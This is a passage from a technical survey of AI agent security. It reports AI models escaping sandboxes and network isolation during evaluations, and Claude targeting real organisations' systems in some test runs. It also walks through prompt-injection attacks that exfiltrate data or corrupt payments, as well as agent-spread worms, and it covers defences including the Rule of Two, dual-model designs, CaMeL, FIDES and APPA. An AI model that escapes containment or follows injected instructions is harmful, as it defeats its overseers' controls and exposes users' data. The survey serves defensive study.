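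Limits on reading would not have helped much, since the user had chosen that folder for Claude to work on. The virtual machine also worked as intended. Anthropic writes, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." There was no reason for the receiving servers to reject the files either, because the upload looked like any ordinary customer's.

The destination did not reveal whose account would receive the data. Anthropic's fix was a second check inside the virtual machine, which intercepts requests to the API and reads the credential each one carries. Write c(r) for that credential and c₀ for the token that Anthropic issued to this session. A request to the API now passes only if

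h(r) ∈ A and c(r) = c₀.

The attacker's key fails the second condition. An instruction hidden in a file can still make Claude upload something, but the upload goes to the user's own account. The new proxy also blocks an option that lets a request make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, so an attacker can't use the API as a go-between in that way either.

A proxy that only swaps placeholders for real keys would not have prevented this leak. Such a proxy is meant to keep the user's key from leaking, but this attack used a key that the attacker supplied.

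Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because only the machine has the information the check needs. To the server, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program. But an attacker who gains administrator rights inside the machine may be able to tamper with the check. The flaws that researchers reported in Cowork for Windows did let an attacker remove its network restrictions. The proxy also needs access to request contents that web encryption would normally hide from it, so a bug there could expose more than a bug in a simple destination filter.

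### What an allowed destination grants

Anthropic's engineers now suggest thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function the site offers. They had thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could safely contact, but allowing the API for calls to Claude had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

If F(h) is the set of functions available at site h, an allowlist A gives the agent

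⋃ F(h), taken over every h in A.

A short list of allowed sites can therefore permit a wide range of actions. A programmer might allow GitHub so that an agent can download a library, but GitHub also accepts comments, files and whole new projects from anyone with an account. Whenever a site adds a function, the list can permit more even though nobody has changed it. Allowing a site is thus much broader than granting a capability in Hardy's sense, which covers a single object.

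The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) makes the same point with an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions limited which function of the booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends that a permission specify who is acting, what they may do, to which resource and under what conditions. If one agent delegates work to another, the permission should only get narrower. A sandbox can control whether the agent reaches the booking service, but enforcing the rest of the permission requires a check that uses information about the reservation and its owner.

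Allowlists for incoming code have the same weakness. In October 2026 Willison described a flaw that the security company Parameter Labs had found in ChatGPT. The site accepted scripts only from a few approved domains, including YouTube. An attacker could get one of YouTube's functions to return a script of the attacker's choosing. This was one step in a longer chain that could expose another user's private data. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

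An approved server may also pass data on to a server that nobody approved. The security startup AIR found this kind of flaw in Vercel Sandbox in October 2026. The sandbox contacted only a permitted server, which then contacted the attacker's. A filter on the sandbox's own traffic can't easily detect this, because every connection it checks goes to a permitted server. In Smalley's report, an outside security executive calls a server used this way an "unwitting courier for stolen credentials". AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule out that someone had. According to AIR, Vercel had not yet worked out how to fix it.

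In other cases, the user's browser sends the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an older attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a malicious message led Copilot to hide private data inside a harmless-looking link. The data left when the user clicked the link. Because the request came from the user's browser, it would not have passed through a proxy around the agent.

The obvious remedy is to approve specific functions and accounts instead of whole sites. Someone then has to describe each service's requests precisely enough for a proxy to recognise them, and update the description when the service changes. Anthropic could do this for its own API because it controls both ends. A company whose agents use 50 outside services has a much bigger job. Agents that research the web are even harder to restrict, because nobody can list every safe address in advance. If the agent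 asks the user about each unfamiliar site, people are again faced with approval prompts that they stop reading.

### Whether containment can hold against capable models

A better rule could, at least in principle, close the gaps behind all the leaks above. A more pessimistic view is that no set of rules will contain a sufficiently capable agent for long, because the agent will find a weakness. This disagreement became a public argument in 2026, after OpenAI's models got past network isolation through a shared service while being evaluated with reduced safeguards. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes the two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control.

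Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who look for a middle position, write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that people who work on AI safety have largely treated the incident as a problem of alignment, or giving models the right aims. On the alignment view, a barrier can at best delay a model that keeps trying to get out and keeps getting better at finding flaws. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, likewise reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

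The security company Trail of Bits tested whether a virtual machine could contain GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, and found that the model escaped often enough to remove "all doubt". Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough for an agent with modern hacking skills. Even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display adds code that the agent can attack.

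That result is serious for anyone who considers a standard virtual machine the safe option. It applies less to a machine stripped of its display and other extras, which would offer fewer targets. An ordinary office assistant may also pose a smaller threat than a model chosen for its ability to attack software, though general models keep improving at this too.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the OpenAI incident does not show that containment is inherently ineffective, because the barriers did not fully apply known engineering principles such as complete mediation and least privilege. Those principles have to cover the whole boundary, including every shared service and indirect path. The paper concedes that building and checking such a boundary is difficult, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

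The paper also argues that explicit rules are easier to improve than a model's behaviour. People can explain a refusal by pointing to the rule behind it, and can check both the rules and the software that enforces them against a specification. Tightening the rules also has a predictable effect, since a stricter policy still refuses everything the old one did. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, as the mixed results for Opus 5 illustrate.

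This last argument is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. It depends on the software enforcing the policy correctly, and the pessimists expect capable models to exploit the cases where it doesn't. A shorter list of permitted sites doesn't help if the agent can take over the proxy that enforces the list. Narrow rules do reduce how much code the agent can reach, so it has fewer places to look for a bug.

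The dispute depends partly on how good the failed barriers were. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, thinks they were poor. He argues that an openly available model from 2025 with suitable tools could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way, and that the event surprises only people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. If Ptacek is right, the incident is weak evidence that more capable models can defeat good containment. It is also worrying for other companies, since few have more resources to spend on sandboxes than OpenAI.

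After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had targeted real organisations' systems. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access, and no network limit was in place, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests. One attempt to open an outside website from inside the test environment would probably have exposed the mistake.

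Neither side's evidence settles what will happen with much stronger models. Cases of missing or badly built barriers support the reply in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, while the Trail of Bits test supports the pessimists, because virtual machines are standard products that many engineers trusted. Anthropic acts on both views. It relies on containment for the products it ships, but in April 2026 it judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release. It expected models of similar ability to become suitable for wider release once defenders had strengthened critical systems.

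Green (2026), a cryptographer, says in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. In the part Willison quotes, he argues that agents can spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, through channels their owners permit. In his account, a text takes control of one agent, which then carries the text to the next. Separate sandboxes don't prevent this if the agents share a place where one can leave text and another will read it. Personal assistants already share email, Slack, WhatsApp and documents.

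Green had not seen a worm of this kind in the wild. The argument doesn't assume that the model is good at escaping confinement, so it would apply even if every virtual machine were flawless. A company could stop the spread by cutting its assistants off from email and shared documents, but it bought them mainly to handle those.

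## Splitting the work so that no component has every dangerous power

A company can keep using assistants for email and still limit the effects of a stranger's message. The usual method is to divide the work so that the component that reads the message cannot do serious harm.

Suppose an assistant handles a small firm's mail. Each morning it summarises the new messages for its user. When a message contains an invoice, the assistant saves the file in the accounts folder and adds the supplier, amount and bank account to a list of payments due. Then a stranger sends an email instructing the assistant to send the firm's contracts to an outside address and delete the email.

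### The combination that allows data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

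A mailbox provides two of these at once, because it holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it. If the assistant can also send a message, fetch a web page or show its user a link, it has all three. Willison describes a single GitHub connector that provided all three, because it could read public bug reports, access private projects and publish proposed changes.

Taking away any one of the capabilities prevents the theft. Vendors who fix such flaws usually block the route by which data could leave. But people also combine tools from different suppliers, and no vendor controls the result, so Willison advises users to avoid putting all the capabilities together.

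Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the list covers only data theft. If the firm blocks every way for its assistant to send data out, the assistant no longer has the full combination, but the stranger's email could still make it empty the mailbox or add a false bill to the payments list.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers destructive actions as well. It applies until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

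- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Deleting a message or adding a payment counts as changing state, so the mail assistant has all three properties even when it can't send anything. Meta says an agent that needs all three without restarting in a fresh context should not work autonomously, and that its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

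Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. Each of its three solutions would cost the firm something:

| Property removed | Meta's method | Effect on the firm's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Process mail only from trusted senders | It ignores invoices from new suppliers |
| B | Work without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | It has no real mail to summarise |
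| C | Send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | It can't answer a stranger unaided, and changes to the payments list need similar limits |

The methods in the first and last rows also leave gaps. A trusted colleague may forward a hostile message without noticing the instruction in it. Trusted recipients can also be targets, even if no data leaves the company. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an injected email to a coworker could ask them to approve a risky action or ignore a security alert.

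An agent may sometimes change its pair of properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with access to the internet but not to internal systems. It then gains access to them and permanently loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the agent's context.

A fresh context removes that text only if the agent hasn't saved it. Anthropic warns that an injection in an agent's memory or workspace loads again each time the agent starts. If the mail assistant saves its summaries to a file, a later session that reads the file processes untrustworthy input, even if it opens no mail.

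Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it relies on designers correctly deciding which systems are sensitive.

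Meta says the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer. The rule can also fail when someone has deceived the user, because a filter that trusts employees' text would have let through the prompt in Anthropic's phishing test. If an agent has all three properties and works under supervision, its safety depends on approval prompts, which people often accept without reading.

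### Fixed menus and fixed plans

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They describe six designs that deliberately limit which tasks an agent can do. In each, once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action.

The most restrictive design is the action selector. The model chooses one of several prepared actions to match the user's request and never receives the results. For the mail assistant, the actions might include "show unread messages" and "save attachments from known suppliers". The stranger's instruction has no effect because the model never receives the mail that contains it. But this also means the model can't summarise the mail, and programmers have to write the rules for recognising an invoice. The design suits a customer service chatbot that mostly directs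 people to the right page.

In the plan-then-execute design, the model reads the user's request and writes a list of tool calls before it opens any mail:

1. Fetch today's messages.
2. Summarise them.
3. Save any invoices in the accounts folder.
4. Add their details to the payments list.

The software then refuses any call outside the plan, so the stranger's email can't add a step that sends the contracts or deletes a message. The email can still affect how the assistant carries out the planned steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose plan contains only a search and a move. An injection could make the assistant search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

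In a more flexible version, called code-then-execute, the model writes a short program instead of a list. The program can repeat a step for every message or act only when a condition is true. The model still writes it before reading the mail.

### Keeping the reader away from the tools

In the map-reduce design, the mail assistant uses a separate model call to read each email and answer only whether it contains an invoice. Ordinary code checks that the answer is "yes" or "no" and then saves the invoices. At worst, a hostile email can be misfiled as an invoice, which its sender could also achieve by attaching a fake one. It can't affect how the assistant treats other messages. But the assistant can't summarize emails this way, because each call can return only "yes" or "no".

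A more general design, which Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two years earlier, can produce summaries. It uses two models. The privileged model has tools but never receives untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
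2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the actual email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names, so it can organise the work without reading the stranger's sentence. The one exception is that the quarantined model may choose an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", and the controller can pass that answer on after checking that it is on the list.

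The quarantined model may still follow instructions in the stranger's email. If it drafts a reply using both that email and private messages, it could put private data in the draft, even in characters that don't show on the screen. An image in the summary could also send data to an attacker's server as soon as it is displayed, so Willison would have the controller restrict images and links before the user sees the summary.

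Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. It also treats the user's messages as trusted, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text.

The last of the six designs, context minimisation, deals with some harmful prompts from users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's message before the model writes the quote. This protects the quote, but the message can still affect the query. If someone persuaded the mail assistant's user to request that the contracts be sent to an outside address, deleting the request afterwards would be too late.

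### When the mail has to decide what happens next

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant's sequence of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. If so, fixing the plan before reading that data would take away little of what the assistant can do. *Trident* (2026) disputes this with a request that a manager's assistant might receive. Jane has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event, and the user tells the assistant to handle the requests in it, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. The email contains an invoice and several other requests, so nobody can write the full plan without reading it.

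Requests differ in how much of the plan depends on the contents of the mail. The plan for "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" doesn't depend on them at all. The catering request specifies the sender, the event and the account, but leaves some of the actions to be determined by the mail. With "Do what Jane's email says", the email determines every action, and no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker wrote.

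Existing tests rarely pose this difficulty. Only 20 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo depend on what the agent reads. *Trident* therefore introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. Both sets are artificial, so neither measures how common such requests are in a real office.

The Trident system extends the two-model design. Its planner can ask the quarantined model questions with a limited range of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice and which of three known suppliers sent it. As in Conseca, a model that never receives the email writes the rules for the task. In Trident, that model doesn't receive the planner's requests either. Ordinary software checks every action.

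The software also measures how much the untrusted text can influence the plan. An answer with k possible values costs log₂ k bits. Asking whether there is an invoice costs 1 bit, and asking which of three suppliers sent it costs about 1.58 bits, so the two answers together allow at most six combinations. The planner also learns something when an action fails, and the software charges for that separately. If β is the budget for answers and σ the budget for this feedback, and everything else stays the same, an attacker can produce at most

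2^(β+σ)

different sequences of steps. The researchers proved this and checked the proof by computer.

The guarantee is exact but weak at the budgets real tasks need. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. With 24 bits, there are almost 17 million possible sequences, and one of them could be harmful. The researchers say they set the budgets too high to stop anything, so their test results came from hiding the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user.

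The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on ReplanInject when each task contained an attack. The fixed-plan design is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind.

| Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Plan fixed before reading | 9.8% | 0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% if the user approves every request; 0% if the user rejects every one that shows the attacker's action |

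Fixing the plan stopped every attack, but the agent then finished fewer tasks than one with no defence. Trident did much better at finishing tasks, but it asked the user for approval about once per task, and its 0% attack success rate depends on the user catching every bad request. The researchers deliberately used older models because the newest ones resist many of these attacks without added defences. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing designs, but they don't predict how often a current product would fail.

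Isolation was also rarely the direct cause of Trident's failures. Of 48 failed runs examined, only one failed because the task needed text that Trident keeps hidden. In most of the others, a model made an ordinary mistake, such as choosing the wrong record. Better models could reduce those failures without weakening the separation.

### False values in a correct plan

None of these designs removes the danger of a forged invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can corrupt the values in a tool call, so the mail assistant can follow its plan exactly and still add a thief's bank account to the payments list.

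A name such as $VAR1 doesn't help either. It keeps the privileged model from reading the account number, but the controller inserts the real number when it makes the tool call.

The best remedy is to take the value from a source the attacker can't write to. In the catering example, the injected text says that the caterer's bank details have changed. *Trident* uses the email only to identify the supplier and takes the account number from the company's own records, so the payment never uses the injected number.

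The amount is harder to protect because it appears only in the invoice. Trident accepts the number but caps the payment at $5,000. An attacker who controls the email can still inflate the bill up to that limit, or redirect the payment to one of the other two suppliers in the company's records. The money can't go to the attacker's account unless the attacker is one of those suppliers.

A summary has neither a trusted record nor a cap. If the stranger's email makes the assistant falsely report that a customer has cancelled an order, the user may act on that report. *Trident* lists misleading summaries among the attacks it doesn't stop.

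*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives an example in which someone emails to ask for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. This may be false, but a system that ignores every claim in the email would also refuse a refund that the head of department really had approved.

They argue informally that no fixed policy can avoid this choice. For any action the policy allows only in some circumstances, an attacker can falsely claim that those circumstances apply. If the policy rejects all such claims, it also blocks the action when the circumstances do apply.

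The argument is convincing if the agent has only the email to go on, but software can often verify the claim when the agent decides. A travel system could look up the approval in the finance department's records, as Trident looks up a supplier's account. If there is no record, someone has to contact the head of department or accept the risk.

### Reports from sub-agents

People can also divide a task by hand. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) suggests doing this when a programmer needs advice from public web forums. One session reads the company's code and writes a list of questions. A new session, with web access but no access to the code, finds answers and writes them to a file. The first session then uses that file to fix the problem. The programmer reads each file before passing it on, and the operating system can enforce separate limits on each stage.

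In many products, a main agent now automatically gives parts of a task to sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own contexts, and each sends back a report. Splitting the work this way can reduce the danger from untrusted text. For example, a sub-agent with no tools could read the firm's mail and return only the facts the main agent needs.

Anthropic warns that the same arrangement can create a new route for prompt injection. Suppose the sub-agent reads the stranger's email and reports, "The supplier has new bank details, and the accounts team has approved the change." The main agent might have doubted this claim in an outside email, but coming from its own sub-agent, it looks like the result of an investigation, even though the stranger is still the only source.

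The main agent should therefore trust a report no more than the least trustworthy text the sub-agent read. Willison warned in 2023 that a model's output can carry an injected instruction into the next model, unchanged or reworded. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes injections that spread among sub-agents "as trusted summaries". Rewording can also make an attack harder to detect, because a filter that would have recognised the original email may receive only the summary.

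*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks passed from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that spread through the main agent succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage. For example, a corrupted main agent may send confidential work to a sub-agent that lacks the necessary safeguards.

A main agent can also give a sub-agent's report too much weight even when nobody has planted an instruction. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), two sub-agents reported to a main agent on an untrusted file. One had checked the file's structure without running it, and the other had used a more invasive check. The main agent dismissed the safer check and treated the more invasive one as authoritative. The file was harmless, but the same procedure would have run a malicious file.

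A strict format makes reports safer. The mail sub-agent could return only three things: whether there is an invoice, a supplier's number from the firm's own list, and an amount below a set limit. Ordinary code could reject anything else. A field for "other comments" would let the stranger's words through again. Without that field, the format keeps instructions out of the report, but the report could still be wrong, for example if the sub-agent chooses the wrong supplier.

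## Labels that follow data after the model has read it

In information flow control, software attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to whatever a model makes from that data. This can keep a sub-agent's report from gaining more trust than the text it was based on. The labels also determine what may happen to data after access control has allowed an assistant to read it. For example, an assistant that can read a salary file might be allowed to summarise it for the payroll manager but not for a customer.

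### Secrecy, trust and two rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt a model that Denning published in 1976. Each piece of data has a label for secrecy (public or secret) and a label for trustworthiness (trusted or untrusted). Write a ⊑ b if data with label a may go to a destination with label b. Then

public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted.

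As under the Bell-LaPadula rules, a system may write public data to a secret folder but not secrets to a public web page. Likewise, it may copy a trusted file into a folder of unchecked downloads but not add a stranger's text to a list of approved payments.

Pairing the labels gives four combinations. Data marked (public, trusted) may go anywhere, so that pair is the lowest. The highest is (secret, untrusted). Between them are (secret, trusted) and (public, untrusted), neither of which is above the other. The join of two labels, written a ⊔ b, is the lowest label at or above both. For example,

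(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted).

A lattice is an ordered set in which every two labels have a join, and also a highest label at or below both.

The software then needs only two rules. An output takes the join of its inputs' labels:

label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₙ).

And data d may flow to destination t only if

label(d) ⊑ label(t).

A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

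For an agent, the destination is usually a tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first requires any action with real consequences, such as a payment, to come from a trusted context. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The second policy doesn't stop a prompt injection from triggering a message, but it limits who can receive which data.

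### A salary file, a web page and a harmless email

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to compare company salaries with a public web page about typical pay, then tell an outside supplier she will be ten minutes late. The supplier may receive only public data, and the mail tool requires a trusted decision, so the destination's label is (public, trusted).

| Step | Label of what the model receives | Label of the context afterwards |
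|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | (public, trusted) | (public, trusted) |
| The assistant opens the salary file | (secret, trusted) | (secret, trusted) |
| The assistant opens the web page | (public, untrusted) | (secret, untrusted) |

The model now writes the email, which gets the label of the whole context. Since (secret, untrusted) is not at or below (public, trusted), the software refuses to send it. The email contains no salaries and nothing from the web page, but the software calculates the label from what the model received, not from the words it wrote.

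The order of the steps matters. The email would have gone out if the assistant had sent it first. After opening only the salary file, the assistant could still have emailed a colleague who is allowed to read it. Once it has read the web page, it can't email that colleague either, because a stranger's text may have influenced the decision to send the message.

A join never lowers a label, so if an agent keeps reading, all its output soon has the highest label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and notes that labels are useless once everything has the same one. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, now an old model. When they turned on label checks, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

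Ordinary programs have this problem too, but engineers can usually trace data through them. If a payroll program adds up salaries and also prints "Good morning", analyzing the code can show that the greeting doesn't depend on the salaries. But a language model computes each token from the whole context. "Ten minutes late" may repeat Ana's request, or a hidden instruction may have led the model to encode part of a salary in the number of minutes. Nobody can yet show reliably which inputs shaped a given output.

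*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three lines of research: estimating how much information an output carries about each input, removing inputs to test whether the output changes, and tracing the influence of inputs inside the model. Costa and colleagues describe an existing method of the second kind, by Siddiqui and others. It searches for a smaller set of messages that leads to a similar answer, then has the model answer again from that set alone. The new answer can have a lower label because the model wrote it without the other messages.

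### CaMeL puts the labels on variables

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids much of the explosion by labelling the values in a program instead of a whole context. It builds on the two-model design, in which the model that plans never reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
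2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it in a variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

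Ana's email could now go out, because the privileged model would write "I'll be ten minutes late" into the program before anyone opened the salary file, and the sentence would keep its low label. The software can also refuse a call because of a single value. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the quarantined model finds Bob's address in a chat channel, and the program tries to send him the time of a meeting. The text of the message is trusted, but a stranger could have posted a false address, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call.

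Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks from AgentDojo. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%) with each of the two models tested, about half its success rate with the policies off. Some attacks succeeded without the policies. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model fixed its program in advance, as CaMeL requires, but the program could carry out whatever the file requested.

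CaMeL's protection depends on the interpreter tracking every flow of data, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps. The first is that CaMeL raises a value's label only when the program changes that value. If a program changes a value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance isn't low, but its label isn't raised. The second gap is in the code around the interpreter, which retries failed plans. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, so each retry may reveal another bit of it.

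Garby and colleagues built a system with a computer-checked proof that covers such gaps. The proof guarantees that secrets can't affect what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. CaMeL has no comparable proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists CaMeL's trust in the user's request among its weaknesses, along with manipulated outputs and side channels such as timing.

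CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it. A security team might require an agent to close every incident ticket before it finishes, and checking calls one at a time can't establish that it will. CaMeLoT examines all the paths through the plan before the agent uses any tool. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the failure to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. The analysis simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

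### Labels lost between agents

Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL isn't enough when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a main agent directed two others, one with access to a database and one that could send messages. All three used CaMeL, without additional data policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the database.

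The main agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the main agent as its user, so it trusted the whole request and wrote a new plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent followed its own rules, but the untrusted label was lost when the text passed between them.

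Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values, with their labels, separately from the instructions. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new protocol. The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is too small to show much. The attack they built is better evidence that labels must be sent with the data.

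### FIDES hides data only when it has to

CaMeL's planning model writes a fixed program before the data is read. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the result's label with the context's label. If adding the result would raise the context's label, the software stores the result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.

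The model can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it, in which case the context takes on the higher label. FIDES can record how much information an answer could carry, so a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but refuse a free-form sentence. For example, the planning model can get a yes-or-no answer on whether an email contains a meeting request, then pass the details to the calendar in a variable it never opens.

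Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The cost in completed tasks was still large:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
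| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent did well on travel because the policies allowed many travel tools to use untrusted data. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so better models can recover part of the loss. A better model still can't complete tasks that the policy is meant to block, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file.

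No attacks succeeded in the test, but that result depends on accurate labels, which were unusually easy to choose. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

FIDES also does not guarantee complete secrecy. It stops an agent from copying a secret to a forbidden destination, but an observer may learn something about the secret from which tools the agent uses. If an assistant books a review meeting only for people above a certain salary, anyone who can see the calendar can tell who they are. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but judged it too restrictive, because an agent that had read any secret could then take almost no publicly visible action.

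Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparing label-based defences with undefended agents by tasks completed is unfair. They put the reported loss from these defences at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but the undefended agents in those comparisons act without asking anyone. In practice, many products ask the user to approve any action with consequences, while software that tracks labels needs to ask only about actions it can't show to be safe. In their tests, even basic label tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. People often approve requests without reading them, so asking less often helps, but only if users read the requests that remain.

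### APPA offers a way to continue after a refusal

An agent that is refused may keep trying until it gives up. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that further reading can never clear a refusal caused by too high a label, because reading can only raise the label. Their system therefore gives the agent a list of permitted ways to continue.

APPA checks every tool call twice. Before the call, it calculates the label the context would have afterwards. If c is the context's current label and d is the declared label of what the tool will read, the check uses

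c ⊔ d.

This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. Checking c alone would allow the call, and the software would detect the confidential data only after sending it. APPA checks again when the tool returns its result, before the result enters the context.

If APPA refuses a call, the agent may be able to complete a missing step, have approved software remove the sensitive parts, or ask for permission for that one call. It can also read data in a child branch, which is a temporary copy of the context with the same label. A support agent could use a branch to read a public bug report and return only a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. The software checks their format and discards the branch, so the report's sentences never reach the main context.

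Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios they designed. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On AgentThreatBench, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, depending on the model and prompt, 14 to 28 percentage points less than the undefended agent. On Bench-Corp, it completed 87% to 91%, within about four points of the same agent with enforcement off.

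AgentThreatBench is the fairer measure of how much APPA reduces an agent's usefulness, because Kravchenko and colleagues built Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's own features. With one of the models, removing the child branches reduced success on Bench-Corp from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the other remedies reduced it to 35%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so these features made the agent more useful without weakening the protection. However, the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so the absence of successful attacks is limited evidence that the protection works.

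Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because its attacks no longer work on some new models. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, followed none of them in 160 office runs without a defence. A perfect AgentDojo score with such a model would therefore be little evidence that the defence works.

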